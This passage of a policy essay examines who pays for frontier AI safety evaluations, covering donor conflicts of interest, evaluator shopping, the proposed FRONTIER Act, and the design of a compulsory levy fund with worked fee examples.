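Donors can shape a field by supporting people who already agree with them, so nobody has to change or hide their views. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Companies invite sympathetic academics onto advisory boards or fund their teaching leave, which gives those academics more time and a larger audience than their colleagues. Philanthropists can do the same when they choose grantees.

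Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, half of whom prefer capability testing and half liability. A funder who thinks testing is more urgent supports 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. This produces 40 grantees who prefer testing and 10 who prefer liability, so 80 per cent of the funded work favours testing even though every grantee is honest. If the next 100 applicants reflect that balance, because young researchers join the groups that are hiring, the same rates produce 64 grantees who prefer testing and 4 who prefer liability, which raises the share favouring testing to 94 per cent.

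Moving in the same social circles can have a similar effect. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that auditors speak at the same events as the companies they may have to assess. Another described asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. Those people were clearly still critical, but they would have learned which questions DeepMind's researchers considered serious.

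Even if the assurances that Open Philanthropy, RAND and CSET gave Politico are entirely accurate, they do not address this kind of influence. Open Philanthropy chose to fund Horizon, which then chose its own fellows. RAND and CSET may control their own conclusions, but a funder decides whether to support them before they reach any.

A funder with all its money in government bonds could make the same selection, and produce the same 94 per cent, if it worried mainly about pandemics. Selection is therefore a good explanation of premise 2, the preference for testing, but it supports premise 4 only indirectly. Shares would matter if they made some proposals seem less convincing to the funder, perhaps without the funder noticing. Wei Dai turned down Anthropic shares to avoid that kind of bias.

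The Future of Life Institute's support for both audits and liability suggests that people who fear catastrophe can support more than testing. But one institute with mixed ties to AI investors is not enough to show how owning AI shares affects funders' positions. A useful comparison would need several funders with the same fears, some with AI shares and some without, and a full list of the proposals each had rejected, which funders seldom publish.

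## Ways to pay evaluators without relying on AI investors

Even if donors' AI shares have never affected a grant, an evaluator that relies on their money needs them to keep giving. Legislators could end that dependence by funding evaluation another way, without first determining what the donors want.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published about their models. Developers ran 68 per cent of these evaluations themselves. Funding for the outside evaluations came mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, though the paper counts only funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

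### Who can stop paying

Suppose a test costs $5 million. The table compares five ways to pay for it.

| Who pays | Who can withdraw the money | Who picks the evaluator | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, when the contract ends | The developer | $5 million |
| Investor-donor | The donor, when the grant ends | The donor decides whom to fund, the developer whom to admit | Nothing, if an evaluator has time for it |
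| Unconnected foundation | The foundation, when the grant ends | The foundation decides whom to fund, the developer whom to admit | Nothing, if an evaluator has time for it |
| Government institute | Legislators or ministers | Officials | Nothing, unless the institute charges |
| Compulsory levy | Legislators, by changing the law | The fund's administrator | Depends on how the law sets the fee |

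Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot take it back at will during the funded period. They treat free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. METR, which refuses companies' cash, receives such credits from the labs it works with, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. A donor's power is greatest when a grant is about to run out, so an evaluator with a single three-year grant is freer in the first year than in the third. A foundation with no AI holdings does not gain when AI share prices rise, but it can lose interest and decline to renew the grant.

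Government institutes can evaluate AI without money from AI investors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) puts the funding of Britain's AISI at £66 million a year and says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has substantially fewer resources. Both depend on the government of the day. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre in June 2025 to write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards. A later secretary could give it a different job. Public funding also does not guarantee tests for catastrophic risks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's new AI testing programme will start with quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

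### What happened to credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top AAA rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky subprime mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. The value of these securities collapsed along with the housing market.

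Shopping for an evaluator can help a dangerous model pass even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of three evaluators independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing a model's danger. If an outsider assigns one of them at random, the developer gets a pass 20 per cent of the time. That rises to 49 per cent if the developer can hire them in turn and publish only the report it likes.

Banning payments that depend on the result would still leave auditors under pressure to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may believe its next contract, or its access to the company, depends on a favourable finding.

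Companies sometimes pay for honest tests of their own products. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, tests electrical and other products at the manufacturers' expense. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want the test to be strict. But an AI model that carries out a cyberattack may harm people who never bought anything from its developer.

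Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want developers to hire their own verifiers. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for verification and draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into a field whose expertise is now mostly inside the labs. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would also give independent verification organizations (IVOs) a reason not to be lenient. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. Weil replies that if the government had enough expertise to police verifiers this closely, it would have much less need of them.

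He would replace the verifiers with insurers, because an insurer that accepts a careless assessment has to pay the resulting claims. Car insurers fund safety ratings for the same reason. But he concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a catastrophe is too large for it to cover. Dangerous-capability tests mostly concern such catastrophes, so insurance is a weak replacement for the other ways of funding the tests.

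### Shares held by auditors and by their donors

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, although they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They do recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the audited company and disclose any indirect conflicts, and that other team members disclose any equity they hold. They would allow some shareholders on the team because many experts own shares in frontier companies, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell quickly.

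Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on one client for a large part of their revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent. An evaluator with clients of equal size would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent, which may be difficult with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI might need a higher limit.

METR, SecureBio, RAND and several other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, rules out payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues note that it also advises people not to take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own direct equity in it. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, asks companies to cover the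 cost of some assessments and takes no money for others, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied.

These limits on shareholding, like Illinois's law and Anthropic's own conditions, do not cover donors. An evaluator could get $3 million of its $10 million income from someone who owns shares in the developer it is auditing and still satisfy all of these rules, provided nobody on its staff owns such shares. The duty to disclose financial dependence might reveal the grant, but readers would also need to know what the donor owns.

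A better rule would require an evaluator to name everyone who supplied more than, say, 5 per cent of its income, and to state whether they owned shares in the audited company or its competitors. If such shareholders together supplied more than 15 per cent of its income, the evaluator could not lead the audit. The evaluator in the example, which gets 30 per cent of its income from such a donor, would have to replace half of that money or let someone else lead the audit.

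The rule would also have to cover investors in the evaluated company's competitors, because an Anthropic investor can gain from a bad report on OpenAI. It would have to cover money given through pooled funds too, since a donor could otherwise avoid the rule by giving to an intermediary. Small holdings through index funds could be exempt.

Congress may not need to write this rule itself. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department require IVOs to report their funding sources and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. The bill does not specify whether a donor's shares in AI companies would count against an IVO, so the department could probably decide that they do. But a sudden ban would be risky. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and some of their employers might fail the independence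 test before other funders were ready to pay them.

### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that developers would be required by law to pay into in advance. Developers that did not pay could face legal action. One model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. Another is the system of fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their clinical trials.

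One body would decide which IVOs were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign an IVO to each developer and pay for the work. Developers and IVOs would have no role in governing the administrator, and a public body would approve its budget and fees.

IVOs would bid for each assignment by submitting a plan of what they would test, how, and with what access. A committee would check the bids for technical adequacy, expertise and security, and compare prices only among those that passed. If several IVOs qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or choose one competitively. A developer could object that an IVO had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

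Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting models after developers correct faults. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto this work. An evaluator that knows another team may repeat its test has good reason to be careful. Other parts of the fund would pay for training, better methods and public reports.

The administrator would pay in stages as the IVO completed its work, with no bonus for finding more failures. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how such a bonus, meant to encourage strict testing, can backfire. In the paper's model, AI companies see how much a private regulator invests in its methods before they decide how careful to be. Suppose good methods cost $1 million a year and the regulator earns $3 million for catching an unsafe company. If companies know the regulator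 will catch them, they behave safely, so it catches none and loses $1 million. It then has no reason to keep investing, and the companies can become careless again.

Bova and colleagues would pay regulators every time, unless the government found that they had missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same figures, a good regulator would make $2 million a year, while a careless one could end up with nothing. This works only if the government can discover what regulators have missed, which the reserve for repeat tests would help it do.

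The American precedents support charging a levy more than they support assigning evaluators. Public companies pay for the PCAOB but still choose their own auditors, and drug companies still run the trials that officials review. Taking the choice of evaluator away from AI developers would go further than either precedent, and developers would probably resist it more than the levy.

A voluntary fund would be easier to create but easier to underfund. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the company's decisions about users' posts, and initially gave it $130 million over six years. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objects that Demis Hassabis's plan for a mostly industry-funded standards body would give the labs a say in how much the body could obstruct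 them.

A compulsory fund would make evaluators dependent on its administrator. If the fund paid for nearly all evaluations, an independent verification organization that offended the administrator might have no other customer. Published selection rules, rotation and some foundation funding would reduce that danger. Most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet, so donors may have to keep paying until they do.

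### What a small developer would pay

The effect of a levy on competition depends on how the fee is set. Suppose three developers each need a $5 million test, so the fund has to raise $15 million. It could charge each developer the same amount or the same share of its revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Flat fee | Flat fee as a share of revenue | Revenue-based fee (0.073%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
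| Incumbent | $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% | $14.6 million |
| Challenger | $600 million | $5 million | 0.83% | $437,000 |
| Start-up | $8 million | $5 million | 62.5% | $5,800 |

The flat fee would probably put the start-up out of business, while the revenue-based fee would cost it less than a new computer for each of its engineers. The revenue-based fee also discourages entry much less, because a developer owes nothing until it has sales. A developer that spent $200 million on training would need to earn $205 million to cover both training and the flat fee, but only about $200.15 million to cover training and the revenue-based fee.

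The drawback is that the incumbent would supply 97 per cent of the fund. If its sales halved, the fund would lose almost half its income. Payment in advance and a large reserve would get the fund through a bad year, but a longer decline would require a higher rate.

Kalkar and colleagues favour a sliding scale that also reflects the work involved, including the complexity of the assessment and the number of model families. The workload charge could act much like a flat fee, because a challenger's model may take as long to test as an incumbent's. A legislature that wanted to limit exclusion would have to cap the workload charge for small companies.

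Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a voluntary fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. A compulsory fund could use the same formula, which, unlike a revenue-based fee, would cover a laboratory that had spent billions and sold nothing. But it would also charge entrants before they had any income. A challenger with $2 billion of such spending would owe $1 million, more than twice its revenue-based fee in the table.

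Legislators could go further and subsidise tests for small firms. If ten start-ups a year each needed a $5 million test, three incumbents with $20 billion each in revenue could cover the $50 million total with 0.083 per cent of their revenue. Taxpayers could pay instead, through a government institute that tested small developers' models for free. Either subsidy would protect the public better than exempting small firms from testing, and the results could help a start-up win cautious customers.

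A subsidy does not shorten the wait for a test. In the earlier example, each month of delay cost an entrant $25 million, so a place near the front of the queue could be worth far more than a free $5 million test. The subsidy could also grow quickly if, as Caputo expects, more companies reach the frontier. A hundred full tests a year would cost $500 million. A cheaper screening test could reduce that cost by identifying which models need the full one.

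### What better funding would leave unchanged

An evaluator with a secure income still needs access to the model. Companies have some legitimate reasons to limit that access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that even outsiders who can only send queries to a model may be able to imitate it, extract its training data or get around its safeguards. But Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely, if ever, see training data or a model's internal workings, and often have only days to complete their tests.

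More money would pay for staff and computing power, but a developer could still withhold its records. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give IVOs timely access to unredacted material. Kalkar and colleagues also propose letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

New funders would at first pay many of the same people. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators who move in the same circles as company staff could form an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators can declare the shares they own and recuse themselves, but a common outlook is much harder to identify. Kalkar and colleagues suggest, among other measures, testing evaluators with simulated cases hidden in their ordinary work. These tests would reveal a shared blind spot only if the people who wrote the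 cases did not have it.

Changing who pays for evaluations would also not broaden the narrow set of risks that compulsory tests now cover. For example, the administrator could commission a bias audit of a hiring tool only if the law let it spend money on such audits.

If a levy paid for the evaluators, investor-donors could still fund think tanks, congressional fellows and advocacy groups, and would have more money left for influencing policy.
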